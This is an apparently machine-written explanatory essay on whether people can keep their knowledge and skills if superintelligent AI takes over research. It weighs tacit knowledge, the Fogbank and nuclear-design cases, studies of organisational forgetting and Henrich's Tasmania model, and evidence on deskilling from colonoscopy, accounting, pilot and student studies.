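# Preserving human knowledge as superintelligent machines take over research and decisions

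## What would it mean for humanity to keep its knowledge?

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, machines could come to do most of the world's research and make most of its major decisions. People would then have to ask whether they could keep the knowledge, skills and institutional memory they built up while doing that work themselves.

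Keeping knowledge takes more than storing text. Text is easy to copy, and archives can hold enormous amounts of it, but a shelf of chemistry textbooks in a town without chemists does not enable anybody to do chemistry. We therefore first need to distinguish the different things called knowledge.

### Records, understanding and know-how

A record is any stored trace of knowledge outside a living mind, such as a book, a dataset, a computer program or a formal proof. To understand something is to grasp why it holds, which a person shows by explaining it, applying it to new cases and noticing when it fails. A medical student who can recite the formula for a safe dose may not understand it, and a teacher can check by giving her a case that the formula doesn't fit.

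The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he can't tell which maxim fits the position. Ryle also argued more generally that acting intelligently can't always require consulting a proposition first. People can consult propositions well or badly (they may pick an irrelevant one), so if it did, consulting one intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end.

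Some philosophers reject the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, that a certain way of moving is a way to ride, provided the rider grasps that fact in a practical way. This dispute probably doesn't change much for preservation, because even if they are right, a beginner lacks the practical grasp and won't get it by reading a statement of the fact.

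The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had also used the example of a bicycle. A rider stays up by steering into each fall, and the sharpness of the curve depends on the tilt divided by the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell", and he called the part we can't tell tacit knowledge. It is know-how that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on mainly through practice and supervision. He concluded that a craft disappears if nobody practises it for a generation, citing Stradivari's violins.

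Much of the knowledge people call tacit is only unwritten. A technician who has never noted down which supplier's glassware works could do it in an afternoon. The hard part is preserving what she can't write down.

Organisations have a version of the same problem. Institutional memory is what an organisation knows about its own work and past decisions, and it sits in people and routines as well as in files. It includes the reasons for rules that look pointless to a newcomer.

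### One vaccine, four cases

Suppose a factory makes a vaccine from killed virus. In outline, the staff grow the virus in living cells, kill it with a chemical such as formaldehyde, purify what remains and test every batch. Too little of the chemical leaves live virus in the vial, while too much can damage the proteins that the immune system has to learn to recognise. The written procedure gives times, temperatures and concentrations. The experienced staff know what a cell culture looks like shortly before it goes wrong, and when a strange test result probably comes from the instrument. The factory as an organisation also knows that it filters twice because, years ago, a single filtration let a bad batch through.

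Now take parts of this away.

| What survives | Make the next batch | Catch a bad batch | Adapt to a new strain | Train successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records alone | After trial and error | Only where the written tests cover the fault | Not at first | Not until somebody has relearned the work |
| Experts alone | Yes, for processes they remember | Usually | Slowly, without the old data | Yes, while they are alive and working |
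| Only a machine can do it | The machine does it | People cannot tell | The machine does it | No |

How useful records are on their own depends on who reads them. Virologists from another factory would probably recover the process, though they would ruin some batches along the way. People with no laboratory training would do much worse. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) quotes a passage in which Polanyi and Harry Prosch imagine a layman let loose in an observatory or a chemical laboratory. He would not know how to use the instruments and might well wreck them before making one observation. If he did get a result that contradicted the science, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his own. Untrained people would therefore struggle to restart a field from its library, because when an experiment failed they couldn't tell whether the book or their own work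 was wrong, and so couldn't correct either.

Experts without records are better off for a few years, because they can start making vaccine right away. Most of what they have lost is detail and history, such as exact concentrations, the results of old trials, and side effects too rare for any one person to have seen. They can write some of it down again. But they age, so unless they train apprentices, this case turns into one of the other cases.

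People might well prefer the situation in the last row while it lasted. The vaccine could be cheaper and better than anything the old staff made, and the archive might be complete, including all the machine's own working files. An inventory of documents would look much the same as in the first row. But no person could use those files, and nobody would have reason to notice that until the machine made a mistake or stopped.

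### Trusting experts one cannot check

An obvious reply is that nearly everybody is already in the last row. Most people who take a vaccine could not make it or judge the trial behind it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for beliefs one cannot justify or check oneself. Hardwig's paper defends it.

In Hardwig's formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows what she is talking about. They are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for it gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence. Hardwig supposes that B has not done the inquiry, could perhaps never become competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. He argues that B's belief is still rational, because otherwise we would have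 to accept the absurd conclusion that the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

Hardwig calls the old advice to think for oneself a romantic ideal. Someone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can ask a second doctor about the first, but then she has to trust the second doctor.

Specialists are in the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured the production of short-lived particles containing the charm quark. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that counted. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would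 not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

Hardwig offers two possible answers to the question of who knows the result, and leaves the choice to the reader. One is that a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it. The other is that the community knows the result but no individual does, so a member may say "we know" but not "I know".

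Dependence is therefore old, and it is hard to see how modern science could do without it. The question is what changes when the last human specialist in a subject has gone. Hardwig says a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. He was writing about people, but A in his formula could also be a machine, provided that B has good reason to think the machine has done the inquiry. A patient could trust a machine's vaccine on the same general grounds as a company's.

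The difficulty is how B gets that good reason. Hardwig admits that a layman asking questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. He also says a layman may reject an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these problems matter less among experts, because an expert's peers will discover them. Without human peers, the checking would fall to other machines, or to people who lack the expertise and must judge from outside. One way they can do that is by looking at results. If vaccinated children stop catching the disease, hospitals will see it, and a person doesn't have to be a virologist to recognize that as good evidence. This check is much less useful for a decision whose effects take fifty years to appear.

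The community answer has a different problem. If the evidence and the understanding are in a machine, "we know" is true only if "we" includes the machine. Anyone who excludes the machine has to accept that humanity could possess a result and benefit from it every day, yet not know it.

### Russell's trillion years

Until now every such chain has ended in people, who had to learn from other people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that more than one hundred billion people have lived, and that they have spent on the order of one trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. He gives no calculation for the figure. It comes to about ten years per person, which seems low for anyone who grew up and high for the very many who died as small children. It is believable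 as a rough order of magnitude, and the argument doesn't depend on a more precise figure.

Russell argues that civilisation has continued only because each generation has re-created it in the minds of the next. Writing helps, but "paper does nothing until the knowledge recorded thereon reaches the next person's mind". People can increasingly put knowledge into machines that act on it without any person learning it. Once the practical need to teach has gone, Russell thinks this shift would be very hard to reverse. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said more bluntly that people put in a trillion person-years of teaching and learning because they had to.

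Russell says all that learning would then be "lost", a description that can fairly be questioned. In his scenario, vaccines still get made, and the machines may know more than people ever did, but people lose their own abilities. Whether that is a catastrophe or a reasonable trade depends on what those abilities were for.

By the definition above, a program is a record, like a book, but it can also do work. In May 2023 Russell told CNN (2023) that a sheet of paper can sound intelligent because it carries information from somebody who is, and that nobody knew where language models, the systems behind chatbots, fell between the sheet of paper and a human. An AI system that can do the work unaided is clearly more than a sheet of paper, but that does not make it a substitute for a person who understands, at least if the aim is for people to keep their knowledge.

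### AI in research by late 2026

By October 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics and carrying out research tasks that people had set them, while superintelligence remained hypothetical. Some of the trends that led there have been measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing power behind notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that the best models went from little better than guessing on hard science questions in early 2023 to outscoring PhD-level experts by March 2025. The systems had improved further by late 2026. The rest of their case is forecast. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware, and conclude that once machines match the world's human researchers, machine research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human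 research effort grows by less than 5%. They infer that a century of technological progress would take less than a decade. This assumes that the trends last until machines can stand in for human researchers, which nobody has measured.

Even a much weaker version of the forecast would make preservation harder, because people do not learn any faster when research speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its old pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At the full rate they forecast, a student's field would make fifty years of progress at the old pace during a five-year doctorate. They expect research to speed up most in subjects like mathematics and computer science, and less where work has to wait for experiments, as in drug development. Human vaccine-makers might therefore keep up for longer than human mathematicians.

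### Three standards of preservation

People who talk about preserving knowledge can mean at least three things by it, and the cost rises steeply from one to the next.

In the least demanding sense, humanity keeps its knowledge if the record exists. For a vaccine, this means that a legible, genuine copy of the procedure survives somewhere, along with the data behind it. An archivist can establish this without knowing any virology.

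A stricter standard is that some people can use the record. Given the files and a working laboratory, they can make a safe batch and recognise an unsafe one. Someone has to make a batch to test this, because inspecting the archive can't show whether anyone is able to. The standard also sets no minimum number of people, so five elderly specialists in one city would meet it today, though they might not within ten years.

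The most demanding standard is that people can extend the knowledge. When the virus changes, they can work out why the old vaccine has stopped protecting people and design one that does, without existing instructions to follow. This requires full understanding and people who have practised research as well as read about it. A society could meet this standard in some subjects and settle for less in others, as every country that imports its vaccines already does. Those countries, however, rely on specialists abroad who can still do the work.

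## How has knowledge been lost while the records survived?

Fogbank is a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads. The country's production plant for it closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and found that it needed Fogbank again. The agency had no specialists abroad to ask, and it did not produce the material successfully until 2008.

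### Relearning Fogbank

The most detailed official account of the Fogbank case is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained from the old facilities. Fogbank is therefore only a partial example of knowledge being lost while the records survived.

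NNSA saw the problem at the start and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant two years early to give staff time to relearn the process, have them practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case this failed. But it carried out very little of the plan on time. The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated the time needed to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about the safety rules, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle the dispute.

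Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and resumed in 2004. Staff there learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, as the retired workers presumably knew. NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. GAO points out that NNSA had warned against this kind of reasoning in its review of an earlier warhead programme.

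In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to the production problems and $23 million to the substitute, which NNSA had resumed work on. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

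NNSA rejected part of this account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied losing the recipe or forgetting how to make the material. It said it had needed to recreate a production capacity from nothing, that retirements had made this harder, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation can have a recipe and still need years to make the product.

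It is less clear how much of the delay came from lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a campaign group, blamed poor planning and incompetent management at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The dates support this view, since the plant opened about a year late and the programme ran late by about the same amount. On this reading, NNSA needed two years of practice because skills had been lost, but bad management left it with only one.

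If a machine took over a production line, the line's workers would retire or move on much as Fogbank's did, and their equipment would probably go too. But NNSA knew early on that it had a problem, because nobody was making Fogbank and the Navy wanted its warheads. If a machine kept making the material, there would be no shortage to alert anyone. NNSA could also call on people at other weapons sites and in private industry who had kept up related skills through other work. There would be far fewer of these people if machines did that work too.

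### Uninventing the bomb

Some people would welcome the loss of knowledge about how to design nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that these weapons can be uninvented, contrary to common belief. They claimed that designing them depends on tacit knowledge, which would die with the last designers if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, even if the physics textbooks survived. A government that later wanted the weapons would have to repeat something like the original invention.

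Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mostly historical. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their summary for newspaper readers, recounts how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority. They set out simply to copy the design, but this took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also tried to copy it, with several scientists who had worked on the American project. It too took longer than the Americans had, ran into many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different design.

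These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which Mackenzie and Spinardi say took a massive effort. Nobody knows how long the copy would have taken if the industry had already been in place. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. And anyone starting again would know that the weapon works, which the first inventors did not. "Uninvented" is therefore too strong a word for most of what they describe, although their academic paper does say that they mean it in a qualified sense. The comparisons are fairly good evidence that a good description saves a skilled team less time than one would expect.

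MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American weapons designers bear more directly on automation. By the 1990s the weapons laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that using them still required human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast. Worried about this loss, the laboratories started an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists were writing down detailed know-how for it before it was lost. Such an archive can save what the designers had simply never written down, but if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, it can't save their judgement.

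Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to undo, along with the loss of materials and institutions. This fits Fogbank, where the plant and the people disappeared together. It also suggests that keeping a capability requires keeping more than its experts.

Only experts could use the designers' programs, so the laboratories had a practical reason to keep training a few. A superintelligent designer would not need human judgement, so the number of human experts could fall to zero without interrupting the work.

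### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have tried to measure such losses. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) looked for them in the production of the L-1011 TriStar, using Lockheed's own figures for the direct labour that went into each plane. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984.

Engineers had known since the 1930s that planes get cheaper to build with practice. The usual rule was that each doubling of the total number built cuts the labour per plane by about 20%. Lockheed's TriStar followed this pattern at first, and plane 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth of what the first one took. After that the hours went up again, although Lockheed, like other aircraft makers, avoided significant changes to its process once production was under way. The rule can't explain the increase, because the total number of planes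 built never falls.

Benkard therefore replaced the total with a stock of experience that fades:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes finished last month

If δ is 1, nothing fades and the old rule applies. Benkard's best estimate was 0.96 a month. Over twelve months that compounds to 0.61, so the firm loses 39% of its January experience by the next January. He also estimated that doubling the stock of experience would cut the labour needed for each plane by 35 to 40%. Together these estimates imply that a plane would need roughly 35 to 45% more labour after a year in which the factory built nothing.

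The formula also means that a firm producing at a constant rate eventually stops adding to its experience. The stock levels off at 25 months' worth of output, because the firm then loses as much each month as it gains. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. If it lasted, the higher rate would sustain the experience of about 88 planes and the lower rate that of about 8, however many planes the company had built before.

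There are rival explanations for the rise in hours. Machinists went on strike in late 1977, but Benkard's tests for an effect of the strike did not succeed. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane, which shared only about 70% of its production tasks with the other versions. This explains part of the rise, but not why the shorter version itself became steadily less efficient to build for about two years. Forgetting explains that decline, and including it makes the model fit the whole series much better.

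Benkard couldn't tell from his data whether individual workers forgot or the firm lost track of who knew what, but he doubts that one person's skills could fade so quickly. Staff turnover probably caused most of the loss. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them. Under the union contract, workers with seniority could also move up into vacant jobs or take the jobs of junior colleagues, and in this industry a single vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. An experienced riveter might therefore still work at Lockheed, but in a job that was new to her.

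Estimates differ widely on how quickly American shipyards lost what they had learned from building Liberty ships, the cargo vessels they produced in large numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that this learning faded rapidly. Their estimates suggest that a yard kept about 75% of its experience from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources from the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found much lower rates of forgetting that "may well be zero". A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours to build it, and a model that leaves out the switch would count the extra hours as forgetting.

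*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson's separate study of the same yards, found that part of the measured gain in productivity came from lower quality, and that estimates of learning changed once he included new data on equipment investment. If researchers can mistake better equipment or worse ships for learning, they can misjudge forgetting too. Thompson's data are richer, so his estimate is probably the better one for the ships. Benkard's 39% is a careful estimate for one product that is slow and labour-intensive to build, but a poor guide to other kinds of work.

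Lockheed also never stopped building TriStars altogether during those years. If machines did all the work, people would gain no new experience, and at Benkard's rate about 9% of their original stock would remain after five years. That estimate applies the formula well beyond its data. The formula also measures efficiency, so keeping 9% of the experience does not mean keeping 9% of the ability. A crew that needs several times as many hours can still build an aeroplane, as Lockheed's did with the first TriStar.

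### Henrich's model of skill in small groups

Lockheed could at least hire new workers and put them beside experienced ones. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled what happens to a skill when only a small group of people could teach or learn it. His model concerns societies without writing, so it describes how skills pass between people who have no records to consult.

Suppose N people in each generation learn a craft, such as making fishing nets, and all try to copy the best net-maker of the generation before. We can work out in three steps how their average skill changes.

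1. Copying is imperfect. The most common result is a learner who falls short of the best net-maker by an amount α. Learners also vary, and Henrich describes the variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose width is β. The average of such a curve lies a little above its peak, by γβ, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The new generation's average is therefore the best net-maker's skill, minus α, plus γβ.

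2. The best net-maker was better than the average of her own generation. If skills in that generation followed the same kind of curve, the best of N people stood above the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Larger groups have better best people.

3. Adding the two gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change = −α + β(γ + ln N)

The first term pulls skill down and the second pushes it up. They balance when the number of learners is

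N* = exp(α/β − γ)

With fewer than N* learners, the average skill falls in every generation, and with more than N* it improves. The ratio α/β is high when a craft is hard to copy relative to how much learners vary. The threshold N* is about 616 learners when α/β is 7 and about 1,674 when it is 8. Each further increase of one in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

At α/β = 7, only about one learner in 1,100 becomes better at the craft than the person she copied. A group of 4,000 will usually have a few such learners in each generation, and everyone in the next generation can copy them. A group of 300 will usually have none, so the next generation copies someone worse than the last one did, and the craft declines without anyone having to forget anything.

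Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that both practices disappeared within roughly the last 4,000 years. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived on the island, and they had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich attributes this to isolation, which left fewer people to learn from one another.

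The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on climate and the risk of going hungry, and that population size explains little. Other archaeologists have suggested that giving up fish made sense where seals and shellfish supplied more fat. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues also criticized the model's assumptions, pointing out that hunter-gatherer children mostly learn from their parents rather than seeking out the best practitioner in the population.

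Henrich's answer to the first objection is that people on the nearby mainland, in a fairly similar climate, kept the more complicated equipment. He and his colleagues answered the second by saying that the result also holds in models where children first learn from their parents and later copy someone more skilled. They added that the theory depends on how many people are in contact, which can differ greatly from the total population. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count how many people were in contact in Tasmania 4,000 years ago.

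Tasmania is a single, disputed example and only weak evidence for the model. With 4,000 learners, the model predicts that skill declines only if α/β is above about 8.9, and nobody has measured α or β for bone tools or fishing. The model could fit almost any loss if the ratio were assumed to be high enough, or the circle of contacts small enough. Some laboratory experiments, in which larger groups retained difficult tasks better than smaller ones, provide better evidence.

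For modern specialities, N is the number of people learning the craft from one another, and automation could make that number small even in a world of eight billion people. Unlike modern specialists, though, the Tasmanians had no books, recordings or visitors. Good records and good teaching reduce α, as machine tutors might, and reducing it by just one β cuts the threshold by almost two-thirds. People with a library can also learn from a master who died long before they were born, whereas in Henrich's model everyone has to learn from the generation immediately before. The thresholds of 616 and 1,674 are therefore not estimates of how many virologists a country needs. But a speciality with very few learners still depends heavily on an occasional exceptional one, and may have to wait a long time for one to appear.

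### A proof that few people could explain

Mathematics has some of the best records of any subject, but mathematicians still came close to losing their knowledge of one of its largest theorems. A finite group is, roughly, the set of symmetries of some object together with the rule for combining them. Simple groups are the ones that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, a little like prime numbers. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved that the list is complete, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred papers totaling well over 10,000 pages.

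Nearly all of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was in libraries, but very few people knew how the papers fitted together, which arguments were still needed and where the weak points were. One large case depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Specialists came to know about the gap, but someone working from the journals alone would have had trouble telling a missing argument from one they had failed to find. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

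Once the leading experts announced that they had solved the field's main problem, young mathematicians had good reason to work on something else, and the people who understood the proof grew older without many successors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had done much to organise the original effort, began a second-generation proof in the 1980s with Richard Lyons and Richard Solomon. They set out to put the argument in one place and in a sensible order, and expected it to take about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. By 2023 the project had reached its tenth volume and was still unfinished.

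If machines settled the main questions of a subject, they could drive students away from it, as the group theorists did when they settled theirs. Human understanding of the subject would then be harder to rescue. Gorenstein and his colleagues could reorganise the first proof because they had helped to build it, and when a step was obscure they could often ask the person who wrote it. If a machine had written a proof of the same length, no one would already understand it, and people would have to learn it from the text or from the machine.

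## Do people lose skills when machines do the work?

The group theorists had learned their subject before they moved on from it, but someone who hands work to a machine may not have. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years and then leaves them to software may get worse at reading them. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Her trainee, who has only worked with the software on, may never become good at reading scans. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire an ability because a machine did the work the person would have learned from.

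A deskilled radiologist can usually relearn faster than a beginner can learn, and she remembers what a good reading looks like. A trainee who never learned the skill needs a teacher, and if all trainees are like him, eventually there will be no one left to teach it. Never-skilling is therefore probably a greater danger to preserving knowledge than deskilling, although the best-known study is about deskilling.

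### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this share at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres ran the software on only some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

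Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

It is much less clear that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. This is more plausible because doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. That gap could be chance, but helpful software should have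 raised the figure if the patients had stayed the same.

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They did nearly half of their examinations unaided in the second period, so they still had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. Someone used to the software's help may search less carefully without it, and this effect could wear off quickly.

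A newer trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

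The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be real but temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though those doctors were also gaining experience, which complicates the comparison.

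The Polish result is weak evidence that experienced doctors forget how to do their jobs, but it is a reason to run a better trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study.

### When the software goes away

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, its accountants had used a specialised program to manage the firm's fixed assets, including calculating their depreciation. In 2015 the firm decided to switch to a general accounting system that did not automate this work. The accountants then had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found that they had forgotten how to do some of them. The original program did not use AI.

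*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how this could happen without anybody choosing it. As the accountants relied more on the program, they became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers can both miss this kind of erosion. A shortage of Fogbank had alerted the weapons agency to its problem, but the firm had no such warning until it withdrew the program.

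The evidence comes from 18 interviews with 16 people, and only two of the employees in the first round of 13 worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants before the firm introduced the software, so the researchers relied on what people remembered being able to do. The case shows that this kind of loss can happen and go unnoticed, but not how common it is. Adopting the software may not have been a mistake, since Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial. Ten years of saved work could well be worth one difficult transition, as long as somebody can still teach the accountants what they have forgotten.

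Researchers can test pilots more directly, because a simulator lets them safely switch off the automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

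A larger study was less reassuring about hand flying. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach manually in a simulator, and reported in 2016 that long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The comparison isn't an experiment, because pilots aren't assigned to long-haul routes at random, but it covers years of ordinary work, and lack of practice is the obvious explanation.

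The two studies of pilots reached different results on how well hand-flying skill lasts, perhaps because a precise landing approach is a more sensitive test. In both, ability depended on what pilots had been doing recently. Casner's result is more worrying for research and decision-making, which consist mostly of thinking.

### Learning with the answer available

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the largest randomised experiment on never-skilling, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey (summarised in Tsipursky 2026, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*). Some students practised mathematics without AI, some used an open chatbot that would supply answers, and some used a guided tutor that gave hints. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had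 practised without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

The guided tutor therefore seems to have prevented the harm without producing any measurable benefit, despite the very high practice scores. The comparison between the two tools is imperfect, however, because the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions and advice from teachers, whereas the open chatbot often made mistakes. Its users may have done poorly on the exam partly because they learned wrong methods. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so that part of the problem has probably shrunk, but they also make copying answers even easier.

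Adults learning something for work show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where they did the research, reports that the assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people would need to supervise a machine. The assisted group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

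Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
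| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The two programmers with the highest scores may have been the most curious. The trial also measured learning within about an hour, from one short exercise, so it can't show whether people who delegated would have caught up on the job. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that can code without a series of prompts.

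Brief exposure to AI can also hurt people's performance on tasks they already know how to do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked on fractions for about ten minutes, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the assistant skipped more of these problems than the others did, and solved 57% of them compared with 74%.

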